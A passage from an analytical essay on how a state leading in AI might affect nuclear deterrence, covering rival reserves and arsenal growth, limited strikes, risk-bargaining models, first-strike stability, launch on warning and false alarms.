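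Keeping a reserve usable for months is difficult. Brown's review found that American reserve forces, and their supporting communications and intelligence, might need to last weeks or even months after the first attack but could not yet do so. Without intelligence, commanders would have to strike "in the blind" at places they expected to remain valuable. A rival that had set off warheads in space might have destroyed the satellites it needed to watch the rebuilding. Submarines are the obvious place to keep a reserve, but they usually carry food for only about three months, and their home ports might be destroyed.

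Meanwhile the leader would be searching for the reserve and repairing its defences. If it cut the share of warheads that got through from 13 to 5 per cent, the same 100 warheads would destroy about 23 per cent of the scarce input instead of half, and the delay would shrink from a year to about four months. So a rival would have to strike after rebuilding became visible but before the new interceptors were ready. The faster the leader could build, the shorter that interval would be.

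### Building more warheads

A rival could also restore its threat by enlarging its arsenal before a war. In 1969, Ivan Selin, a Pentagon analyst, expected the Soviet Union to do this, as Burr recounts. Government models showed that more American missiles and missile defences could greatly reduce deaths in the United States, but the Soviet Union could then build up its own forces and kill many more Americans. Selin concluded that a major damage-limitation programme was not feasible.

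In the test case, a rival would need about 1,540 warheads to survive the leader's first strike in order to land 200 through the assumed defences. If China lost two-thirds of its arsenal in that strike, as the test case implies, it would need about 4,600 warheads in total, or 4,000 more than it had in early 2025. Carl Shulman's *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020) puts the full cost of an intercontinental missile at $50 million to $100 million, based on Cold War spending. The extra 4,000 warheads would therefore cost $200 billion to $400 billion with one on each missile, and less with several on each. China's official military budget is roughly $250 billion a year, so it could afford this over a decade. Time would be the larger problem, because the expansion would take 40 years at China's recent rate of about 100 warheads a year.

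Shulman's comment also includes an estimate of how many weapons a determined arms race could produce. If the United States and China each spent a tenth of their output on the military, as the United States did in the 1950s, and half of that on nuclear forces, each could build more than 20,000 missiles. Over a decade or so they could accumulate millions of warheads, and he thinks AI and robotics could raise the numbers by orders of magnitude. This rough estimate leaves out limits such as plutonium production, but it suggests that present arsenals are well below what large economies could afford.

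An AI leader could outpace this response if its economy grew quickly and its rival's did not. Suppose both sides start with the same budget and defence costs ten times as much as offence. If the leader's economy doubled every year while the rival's stayed the same size, the leader would be ten times richer after 3.3 years and could then offset the rival's spending. If both economies doubled every year, the leader would never close the gap. China would therefore be much better placed than Russia to respond this way.

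### Returning to cities

Like dispersal, fast rebuilding would make factories less rewarding to attack and give the rival more reason to aim at people. Brown raised a similar problem when he asked Carter whether killing some part of the Soviet population should become an explicit aim if the Soviet Union went further with its plans for shelters and evacuation. The United States did not then target people as such, though it expected attacks on industry to kill tens of millions. Brown's review left the question open for the future but advised against the change at the time. It found no reason to think that targeting people would deter better, and doing so would have taken many weapons away from other targets.

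Some of Carter's other advisers took a different view of what deterred Moscow. The National Security Archive reports that at a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred Soviet leaders. They did not need an explicit policy of killing civilians to make that threat, because everyone present understood that attacking industry would kill them.

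If the rival returned to targeting cities, an AI leader could partly offset the change by building blast shelters for everyone. By the earlier estimate, these would cut deaths per warhead from 100,000 to 30,000, so the rival would need more than three times as many arriving warheads to kill the same number of people. But the rival could still kill a large number, and each death would count against the leader's government however quickly it rebuilt. The rival would also lose support abroad and break the laws of war by openly targeting civilians.

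### Weapons whose harm cannot be contained

A rival that could not get enough weapons past its enemy's defenses might turn to others that did not need to penetrate them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a desperate state could build a bomb that spreads lasting radioactive contamination and threaten to explode it on its own territory, or prepare an engineered disease. Shulman notes that the Soviet Union worked on pandemic weapons for use alongside a nuclear attack, and suggests that swarms of drones might one day kill survivors in their bunkers.

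Apart from the drones, these weapons would probably harm the rival's own people and neutral countries. They are therefore bad deterrents in most disputes, because few governments would carry out such a threat over a piece of territory. The threat would be more believable if the rival's leaders expected to lose everything anyway. An accident could be as deadly as deliberate use, and neutral countries would have good reason to join the leader in stopping the programme. An international treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

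Of all the rival's possible responses, spreading disease would be the hardest for the leader to counter with more money or machines. Shelters with filtered air and large food stocks would protect people for a time, and AI might speed up vaccine development, but the leader could not test its protection against an unknown disease. Its robots would be immune to disease and could tolerate far more radiation than people, so most of its industry might keep running while its citizens died.

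## Whether a threat to ride out a limited strike would be believed

An AI leader might want its defences to give it bargaining power as well as reduce its losses in a war. If rivals believed that it could absorb a small nuclear attack and carry on, they would have less reason to threaten one, and the leader could press its demands harder. But a rival that fired a few weapons would still have most of its arsenal, so rivals would also have to believe that the leader was ready to face the rest.

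### Small strikes and the casualty dispute of 1974

The limited nuclear options that President Nixon called for in 1974 would use a few weapons on chosen targets and hold the rest back. Planners wanted such options because a threat of all-out retaliation is hard to believe when the provocation is small. A president who answered the loss of one air base by destroying Soviet cities would soon lose American cities, so Moscow might expect him to do nothing. A limited strike would leave the enemy with much still to lose, and so a reason to stop. The political scientist Charles Glaser and the arms-control scholar Steve Fetter argue that the targets should be things the enemy values, such as refineries and factories away from cities, and never its nuclear forces (*Should the United States Reject MAD?*, 2016; MAD stands for mutual assured destruction).

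James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, publicly argued for limited strike options that year, saying the president needed an option between all-out retaliation and no response. Twelve years earlier, in a RAND paper, he had wondered which side would prove stronger in a "war of nerves" once the two had begun destroying each other's cities in turn.

Senators wanted to know how limited such a war would be. Schlesinger told them in March 1974 that a Soviet attack on American missile bases might kill 15,000 to 25,000 people. By September the Pentagon had calculated about 800,000 deaths for an attack on every missile field. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then had the Office of Technology Assessment ask outside experts to check the figures. The experts objected that the Pentagon had assumed one warhead for each silo, exploding high enough to produce little fallout, and had expected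 most people to find good shelter. Such an attack would have left many of the missiles intact. When the Pentagon repeated the calculation in 1975 with heavier attacks and ground bursts, it got results from several million deaths to almost 20 million. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study gave a range of 2 to 20 million.

More recent modelling has not produced a lower estimate. In 2023 Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security researcher at Princeton University, published simulations in *Scientific American* that used a year of daily weather records to model the fallout from an attack on all 450 American silos. He estimated that radiation would kill several million people even if everyone had warning and stayed sheltered for four days, and perhaps twice as many without good shelter. The wind changed so much from day to day that almost any part of the contiguous United States could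 receive lethal fallout.

Those attacks would use hundreds of warheads, far more than the ten in the test case's limited variant. But the range in the 1979 study was roughly 100 to 1,000 times Schlesinger's first figure, which was for an attack that favored the defender. An AI leader whose planning software predicted a small death toll would need to check which targets and explosion heights the prediction was based on.

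### Two cities or twenty

Herman Kahn thought that a country's promises to its allies depended on how many of its own people it expected to lose. In *On Thermonuclear War* he described asking Americans how many deaths they would accept to defend Europe. After about 15 minutes of discussion, most gave a figure between 10 and 60 million. These conversations about an imaginary war are a good example of what McGeorge Bundy meant when he accused analysts of living in an unreal world.

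Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, makes a less extreme case in Green, Long and colleagues (2017), an exchange of letters about Glaser and Fetter's article. He argues that saving lives matters at any level of destruction, since any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible. He also thinks a less vulnerable country can hold out longer in a crisis. A Stanton Foundation research summary makes the same argument with a mathematical model and examines it using data on 54 nuclear crises.

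That is a small sample, and governments choose which crises to enter, so the winners may have cared more about the outcome. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats meant to make another country change its behaviour. They found in 2013 that nuclear-armed countries succeeded no more often than others. Kroenig answers that no nuclear-armed country has made such a threat against one with a superior arsenal. This could mean that superiority deters threats, but there have been few pairs of countries in which one could have made such a threat against the other.

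Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, who also wrote in that exchange, treat a nuclear confrontation as a competition in taking risks. A country able to limit damage would emerge from an all-out war as "a functioning, if brutalized, society", and its opponent would not. They think even some chance of limiting the damage is enough, provided the opponent believes it would make the country readier to gamble in a desperate moment. They expect this to matter most when China feels that a vital interest is at risk, because weaker conventional forces would not then be enough to hold it back.

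Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in the 1980s that extra nuclear capability means little once each country can destroy the other, because the possible loss is far larger than whatever is in dispute. Glaser and Fetter apply this to a memorandum that Clark Clifford, then defense secretary, sent to President Johnson. Clifford claimed that the Soviet Union would lose its deterrent if a first strike and missile defences cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. Glaser and Fetter can't think of anything a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths but not at the risk of 120 million. They accept that the smaller loss would be much better if war came anyway.

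Glaser and Fetter estimated in 2016 that an American strike on China's forces would probably leave about 20 warheads of 300 kilotons able to reach the United States. That number is fairly close to the 26 smaller warheads that arrive in the test case, so the United States may once have had almost as much protection against China as the test case gives an AI leader. Glaser and Fetter judged that this protection added very little to American threats, because China could still have killed tens of millions of Americans and cared more than the United States did about Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war. Even so, according to Talmadge (2019), American officials worried about losing the advantage as China made its arsenal harder to destroy.

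Glaser and Fetter's death tolls are much higher than the test case's because they include firestorms and assume that China would hit the most crowded targets. They estimate that 40 equivalent megatons would kill a fifth of all Americans, or about 68 million people today. The test case's 200 warheads amount to 43 equivalent megatons, but its estimate of 20 million deaths counts only those caused by blast. If Glaser and Fetter are right about fire, an AI leader would have to prevent far more damage before its threats became believable.

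Kroenig's critics also replied that survivors of a very large attack might face lives of famine and disease, so saving them would be worth less than he supposes. This reply would be weaker for an AI leader with full granaries and factories that could double every year. Kroenig is right that each city saved matters, but his critics have the stronger argument about threats, because a leader can prefer losing two cities to losing twenty and still refuse to risk two over a distant island.

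### How much risk a stake is worth

A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a country gains S if its rival backs down and loses C if the crisis ends in nuclear war, and that backing down itself costs nothing. If the chance of war is p, standing firm is worthwhile as long as (1 − p) × S is at least p × C. The largest risk the country would accept is therefore:

**p = S / (S + C)**

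The table uses a stake of 10 throughout. The numbers are illustrative and have no units.

| What happens if the crisis goes wrong | Expected loss | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full exchange, no protection | 1,000 | 1% |
| Full exchange, with nine-tenths of the damage prevented | 100 | 9% |
| Limited exchange that is certain to stay limited | 20 | 33% |
| Limited exchange with a 30% chance of becoming a full one | 314 | 3% |
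| The same, with nine-tenths of all damage prevented | 31 | 24% |

The second row illustrates Green and Long's argument, as a country that has cut its losses tenfold will accept nine times as much risk. The fourth row supports Glaser and Fetter. A 30 per cent chance of escalation accounts for 300 of the 314 units of expected loss, even though a limited exchange looks tolerable by itself. If the limited strike did no damage, the acceptable risk would still rise only from 3.1 to 3.2 per cent. So a defence that worked well against ten warheads but failed against 200 would barely improve the leader's bargaining position.

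Running more risk also offsets the benefit of protection. An unprotected country that accepts a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 10. A protected country that accepts a 9 per cent chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 9. It is hardly any safer, and its unprotected rival is in nine times as much danger. Glaser and Fetter make a similar objection to Kroenig, arguing that pursuing damage limitation could raise the chance of war enough to outweigh the lives it saved.

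Leaders do not calculate like this. If Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at one in three and any such war would have been nuclear, the formula implies that he thought winning would be half as good as a nuclear war would be bad. More likely, he thought that many such wars would not become nuclear, or that backing down would also be very damaging.

### Powell's model of a crisis

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, allows for the cost of backing down. He defines a country's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to prevail:

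**R = (w + s) / (w + d)**

Here w is the value of winning, s is the loss from submitting and d is the loss from a nuclear attack. If s is zero, the formula reduces to the simpler one. If s equals w, the acceptable risk in the example with no protection doubles to 2 per cent.

Powell builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that neither side could credibly threaten to start an all-out war deliberately, but either could let a crisis continue, making it more likely to get out of control. Powell compares this to an auction in which both sides bid risk. The side that drops out first loses, but both have run the risk built up by then. If everyone knows which side has more resolve, the weaker one gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks the other might quit first. Countries also run much less risk than the most they would accept, because the other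 side may give way early and staying in longer is dangerous. In one of his examples, a country willing to accept a risk of up to 10 per cent runs a risk of about 1.5 per cent.

Missile defence reduces d. As another illustration, suppose a rival cares five times as much about the dispute as the leader does, so its stake is 50, and it would lose 1,000 in a war. Its resolve is then 4.8 per cent.

| Share of damage the leader prevents | Leader's resolve | Rival's resolve | Likely result |
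|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.8% | Leader gives way |
| 80% | 4.8% | 4.8% | Each may expect the other to give way |
| 87% (as in the test case) | 7.1% | 4.8% | Leader is ahead, but perhaps not visibly |
| 99% | 50% | 4.8% | Rival gives way |

A partial defence could therefore be more dangerous than either no defence or a nearly perfect one. In Powell's full model, too, missile defence against a determined small nuclear state had to be almost flawless before it made a nuclear attack less likely than with no defence. As the defence improved, the chance of a weapon landing on American soil also rose at first, even though the defence stopped some weapons. Until the defence was very good, it made the United States only slightly more likely to intervene.

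In this result, the protected country knows how good its defence is, and it presses harder because it has less to lose, not because it is overconfident. On average it gains from having the defence, but a nuclear strike becomes more likely. Powell calls his figures only suggestive, and he treats all nuclear attacks as alike, whether they involve ten warheads or 200.

In another paper, Powell adds conventional military power to the model. The more likely the defender is to have greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses, because more force would also bring more risk. For the same reason, an AI leader with much better conventional forces might have to hold many of them back.

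### Seeing the defences and trusting them

A defence can make the leader's threat more believable only if the rival knows about it. Shelters, radars and satellites are easy to see, but the leader would want to hide how its sensors tell warheads from decoys, because the rival could use that knowledge to build better decoys. This secrecy would help keep the defence effective, but it would also give the rival less reason to believe the defence works.

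The rival also needs some idea of whether the leader trusts its own system. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani asked whether a president would simply accept officials' assurance that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Sam Winter-Levy added that nobody can rehearse an attack on every submarine, or test malicious software on an enemy's real command network without seeming to start a war. A president who knew this would probably be more cautious than the system's predictions suggested.

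Doubt about the protection quickly removes most of the leader's advantage. In the first example, protection reduces the loss from 1,000 to 100. If the leader thinks there is an even chance that it will fail completely, the expected loss is 550 and the acceptable risk falls from 9 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If the leader thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of working, the acceptable risk is 5 per cent. Green and Long emphasise that even an uncertain defence can affect the rival's decisions. Glaser and Fetter accept this but reply that uncertainty should make the effect smaller.

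A mismatch in beliefs is more dangerous than shared doubt. If the leader trusted its defences and the rival thought they were useless, the leader would press on while the rival waited for it to retreat. China might well make the rival's mistake. Glaser and Fetter write that it has long said a very small number of weapons is enough to deter essentially any American attack.

The rival must then expect the leader to act on its advantage. Spending heavily on defences might help by showing that the leader values the allies it has promised to protect. Glaser and Fetter warn that this depends on the rival's motives. A government that mainly fears attack would probably see the spending as preparation for one.

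### Ten warheads with 190 in reserve

In the limited variant, the rival fires ten warheads to make the leader stop fighting. The next table assumes a 30 per cent chance that the exchange goes on until the rival has fired all 200. It also assumes that the leader values winning as much as preventing 100,000 deaths. All these figures are illustrative, and the table uses the earlier averages for deaths per warhead.

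| Preparations | Deaths if it stays limited | Deaths if it becomes a full exchange | Expected deaths | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 20 million | 6.7 million | 1.5% |
| Missile and air defence | 130,000 | 2.6 million | 870,000 | 10% |
| The same, plus blast shelters for all | 39,000 | 780,000 | 260,000 | 28% |

On these assumptions, the preparations change the leader's position a great deal, mainly by weakening the 190 warheads in reserve. But the calculation treats every death as equal, and Bundy thought that losing even one city would be a catastrophe for any government. If the leader counts the loss of any city at all as another million deaths, the acceptable risks become about 1.3, 6 and 8 per cent. Shelters then add little, because they can't stop a warhead from reaching a city.

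The defence could also make it harder to keep a nuclear exchange small. Because only about 13 per cent of warheads get through, a rival that wanted ten to land would have to fire about 77. The leader might mistake 77 warheads on radar for the start of an all-out attack and respond accordingly.

The leader could use limited nuclear options of its own to discourage the first strike. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* revives Schlesinger's idea of such options because the United States can no longer limit damage from China, and China could threaten escalation to stop it from defending its allies. Glaser and Fetter agree that the United States should prepare limited options but see no need for damage limitation as well. They expect China to hold back because even a small strike could lead to a series of larger ones.

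Green and Long think this is inconsistent. They ask why American damage limitation would push China into starting a limited exchange early if China would be too frightened to start one. Glaser and Fetter reply that China would probably hold back in most wars but might not in a war over something vital. That seems a fair answer, and a war over something vital is also when an AI leader would most need its threat to be believed.

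### Reasons to hold back

Harm that defences can't prevent might still deter a protected country. Soot from the cities it attacked could cause famine in countries outside the war. A government that cared about those deaths, or about how the survivors would treat it, would have to include that harm in C.

Allies would be more exposed than the leader. In 2016 China already had mobile missiles able to reach Japan, Taiwan and Guam, and Glaser and Fetter thought these would be much harder to destroy than the few that could reach American cities. A rival could respond to the leader's new defences by threatening the leader's allies instead. An ally within range might then refuse to let the leader use its bases, even if the leader was taking the risk to defend it. This would weaken one of the main arguments for damage limitation, that it makes promises to defend other countries more believable.

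Public opinion could make the threat more or less believable. When the US Army began preparing missile-defence sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle in the late 1960s, residents protested against nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and in 1969 President Nixon moved the programme to remote missile bases. Filling the shelters in every crisis would probably alarm people even more. But Americans sometimes support using nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. Iran could not have struck back with nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence of how people would feel if their own cities were at risk.

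Opinion would probably change again after a strike. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and American troops then fought in Afghanistan for nearly twenty years. A president who had lost tens of thousands of people to a nuclear weapon would be under great pressure to retaliate heavily, even if the plan had been to ride out the strike. If that pressure raised the chance of a full exchange from 30 to 60 per cent, expected deaths with missile and air defence would rise from 870,000 to 1.6 million, and the acceptable risk would fall from 10 to about 6 per cent.

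## How rivals react while the defences are being built

A country leading in AI would need years to build its interceptors, shelters and dispersed factories. During that time, its rivals could add warheads or prepare to fire their existing ones sooner. The second option is quicker and cheaper, but it makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

### Firing before the warheads land

A country under nuclear attack can wait for the explosions and retaliate with whatever weapons survive, or it can launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Officials also use the term "launch under attack", usually for a launch after two kinds of sensor have confirmed the attack. These are typically satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track the warheads. Some writers use the term only for launches after the first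 explosions.

Pimpale notes that submarine missiles on low, flat paths could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. If a rival took four minutes to detect and confirm such an attack and three to launch its own missiles, its leaders would have about three minutes to decide whether to launch.

A rival that trusts its second strike has little reason to accept that pressure, but the leader's defences give it one. Suppose a rival with 600 warheads expects a disarming strike to leave it with 30. With no defence, those 30 could kill about three million people, which would probably still deter. If only 13 per cent got through, as in the test case, about four of the 30 would arrive, compared with about 65 if the rival instead launched 500 warheads on warning. These figures are illustrative, and a real defence might do worse against the larger attack.

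To guard against an attack on its leaders, the rival could also delegate launch authority in advance. President Eisenhower did this in the late 1950s, allowing some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, and Horowitz (2026) summarises the usual account of it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. If Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would alert the General Staff. If nobody replied, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. On this account, people would still make the final decision, unlike in a fully automatic dead hand. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, though the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was in service.

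Perimeter and delegation could reduce the pressure to launch on warning. A government that knows its forces will retaliate even if it is destroyed can wait to see whether an alarm is real, though it also faces an added risk of accidental launch.

Horowitz expects governments with less confidence in their second strike to take more dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He also thinks people tend to trust a technology too much when it is new. If he is right, a rival unsure of its second strike might rely on AI to identify attacks when the software is least dependable. He acknowledges that militaries have only begun to use AI in this area, so there is little evidence to test the argument.

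### Nuclear postures in late 2026

The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos, ready to launch within minutes of an order. In guidance issued in 2013, President Obama kept the option of launching them under attack but told planners to look for ways to reduce its role. American submarines make an early launch less necessary. The policy may be changing. NBC reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon was working on a new nuclear strategy with more emphasis on short-range weapons, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

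Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024. Soha reports that Russia now treats an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack, and that it may use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that gravely threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. The published doctrine allows nuclear use when Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way. It also lists an opponent's missile defences and weapons in space among the dangers Russia's nuclear forces are meant to deter. So an AI leader's orbiting interceptors would count as a threat under Russian doctrine long before they could stop a Russian attack.

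China's nuclear posture is changing more. For decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack. It still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it is now building what Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike" capability, or launch on warning. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China's infrared satellites could detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that a command centre would receive the warning within three or four minutes. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that the sensors and the chain of command reveal more about the shift in doctrine than the number of warheads. The public estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) is about 600 warheads, the same as in early 2025, with more in production.

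Some Chinese military researchers doubt that China's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports this from a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 Chinese studies. Two of these researchers, at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, wrote that AI and other technologies could shorten the American decision to use nuclear weapons from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The studies are evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but they don't show that AI can find China's missiles, and the investigation quotes no official Chinese statement.

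The worry alone may change behaviour, though. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three RAND workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. They concluded that a system for tracking missile launchers only has to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that fully works.

Treaties do less to calm these fears than they used to. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine then made it harder to resume them. Russia offered to keep the warhead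 limits for another year if the United States did the same, but told reporters in October that it had received no answer. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China, which objects that its arsenal is much smaller.

The presidents of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

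### A measure of the temptation to strike first

First-strike stability is a condition in which neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, add that stability depends on whether each side thinks the other has a motive to strike first. Glenn Kent had come to the subject through damage limitation. His memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes a study he led for the Pentagon in the 1960s. The study found, much as Selin did, that the Soviet Union could overwhelm a damage-limitation programme with a larger attack, at less expense than the programme itself.

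His RAND team's index compares two costs for each country, A and B, and multiplies the results:

**index = (A's cost of striking first / A's cost of striking second) × (B's cost of striking first / B's cost of striking second)**

An index of 1 means that nobody gains by striking first. The closer the index is to zero, the greater the advantage of striking first. RAND's calculation includes a penalty for enemy targets left standing, but the example here counts only the damage a country suffers.

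Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads, and a first strike destroys 600 of the other side's. Suppose also that *n* arriving warheads destroy *n*/(*n* + 200) of what a country values, so 200 destroy half of it and 1,000 destroy 83 per cent. With no defences, a country loses 67 per cent if it strikes first, because the other side has 400 warheads left, and 83 per cent if it strikes second. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 0.8 for each country, and the index is 0.64.

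In the next case, A has enough interceptors to stop 300 warheads aimed at its cities. If A strikes first, it stops 300 of the 400 and loses 33 per cent. If it strikes second, 700 get through and it loses 78 per cent. A's ratio drops to 0.43. The table shows this case and some variations, all illustrative.

| Situation | A's ratio | B's ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
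| A can stop 300 warheads | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Both can stop 300 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Both can stop 300, and a first strike destroys only 100 warheads | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The same, but a first strike also disables the victim's interceptors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| A defends its missile bases instead of its cities, so it loses only 200 warheads to a first strike | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

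In the second row, B gains no more from striking first than before. But B knows that A now gains a lot from striking first, so B might strike first in a crisis.

Kent and Thaler (1990) reached the same conclusion with a much fuller model in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They judged that stability between the superpowers was robust at the time, but that nationwide missile defences on either side would generally erode it. A thin defence against accidental launches or a third country might be harmless, but the first phase of the American programme then under discussion seemed to go beyond that. They also thought both sides would need effective bombers during any move towards strong defences. Bombers are too slow for a surprise attack, but they keep retaliation credible because they don't have to get past missile interceptors. An AI leader that also built national air defences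 would take away this reassurance.

An earlier RAND study, *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (Kent and DeValk, 1986), was more hopeful. It found that the United States could build a defence strong enough to ensure its survival without passing through a period when either side had a great incentive to strike first. The defences had to be able to survive an attack themselves. A stable transition also became less likely if both sides kept building weapons able to destroy silos without protecting their own missiles. The fourth and fifth rows of the table show that when few missiles are exposed to a first strike, neither side gains much by going first, even if both have defences.

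An AI leader's programme would create almost the opposite conditions, at least if it combined interceptors with a better ability to find and destroy the rival's launchers. Paul Chrzanowski, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991) that a country that wants to limit damage needs to be able to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons, but that too much of this ability makes a first strike tempting.

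Shelters and dispersed factories do less harm by this measure than interceptors. If permanent shelters halve a country's losses whether it strikes first or second, the ratio between those losses stays the same. Evacuation favours striking first, because only the country planning an attack can count on having time for it. An AI leader that wanted to frighten its rivals less could therefore put more of its money into permanent protection.

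Chrzanowski warned that models like this index cover only a narrow set of questions and depend on many assumptions, including how many forces are on alert and whether missiles launch promptly. The index also leaves out how likely war seems, so two countries on good terms can have a terrible index and be in no danger. In a crisis, leaders' beliefs about the other side's intentions may matter more than any ratio of damage.

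### How much to believe an alarm

A government's prior belief about how likely an attack is also affects how it should interpret its warning system. Suppose an alarm sounds in 99 per cent of real attacks and in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods. The table shows the results over a million periods under two such beliefs. The figures are illustrative.

| | Attack thought a 1-in-10,000 possibility | Attack thought a 1-in-100 possibility |
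|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Alarms during real attacks | 99 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | 990 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 9% | 91% |

The sensors are equally good in both columns. In calm times, an officer who hears the alarm should assume the equipment is faulty, but in a severe crisis the same officer looking at the same screen should think an attack is probably under way. A rival that believed an AI leader was preparing to disarm it would move from the first column towards the second, even if its satellites and radars stayed the same.

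The known failures happened to governments closer to the first column. In November 1979, a training scenario ran on the live computers of the North American air defence command and showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced warnings in which the number of incoming missiles kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before commanders realised that the displays made no sense.

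In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgement. That may be too strong, because his superiors would also have had to believe the report. In January 1995, Russian radar operators spotted a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached them. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already open when it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

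All four alarms ended harmlessly, but each time the government concerned had thousands of warheads, many at sea, and could safely wait a few minutes. Petrov also reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. That was sensible when a disarming strike needed hundreds of warheads, but it would be less so against an AI leader that might begin an attack with a handful of missiles aimed at command posts.

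AI could improve warning by reducing false alarms. If it cut them tenfold, an alarm in calm times would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real, but people would also have more reason to believe the false alarms that remained. A second sensor with the same error rates would help more. If both reported an attack in calm times, the chance that it was real would rise to about 99 per cent, provided the sensors fail independently. Forged data could fool both, and La Nouvelle Tribune mentions that two Chinese military institutes published an analysis this year of how AI could amplify false information.

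The leader might also be tempted to interfere with the rival's warning system. Pimpale suggests that AI could find software flaws that let an attacker confuse or delay such a system. A rival that discovered the intrusion during a crisis could reasonably take it as the first step of an attack.

### Windows of vulnerability

During construction, the rival can see its position getting worse, since satellites can photograph silo fields and count interceptors in orbit. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that a gain in software may not be as visible. For example, satellites wouldn't show that a new program can now pick out missile trucks in images the leader already collects.

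New deterrent forces also take a long time to build. The US Navy began work on its Columbia-class missile submarines around 2010, expects the first patrol around 2030, and plans to keep the class in service into the 2080s. Geist and Lohn ran their workshops on the assumption that AI can advance much faster than armed forces can buy weapons. A software update could make a country's submarines easier to find 15 years before the country could replace them.

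A rival would have quicker remedies than building a new submarine. Some AI researchers at the workshops thought that any machine-learning system could be fooled, and that states would use this to hide their launchers. Other participants proposed attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI. These measures could take months instead of decades. But a rival that didn't know about the new software wouldn't know that it needed them.

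The United States had its own scare about a window of vulnerability in the late 1970s. Analysts warned that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American silos, years before new American missiles were ready. In 1983 a commission appointed by President Reagan decided that the problem was less urgent than it looked, because the submarines and bombers would survive. The Soviet Union never tried to exploit the window. This suggests that leaders are not easily tempted by a theoretical advantage, though the Soviet Union could threaten only one part of the American force, while a country leading in AI would be trying to threaten every part of its rival's.

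A rival that expects to become defenceless might attack before that happens. This would be a preventive attack, as distinct from a pre-emptive one, which a country launches because it thinks its enemy is about to strike. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its oil was running out and American shipbuilding would soon leave its navy far behind. It did so even though its leaders knew they would probably lose a long war.

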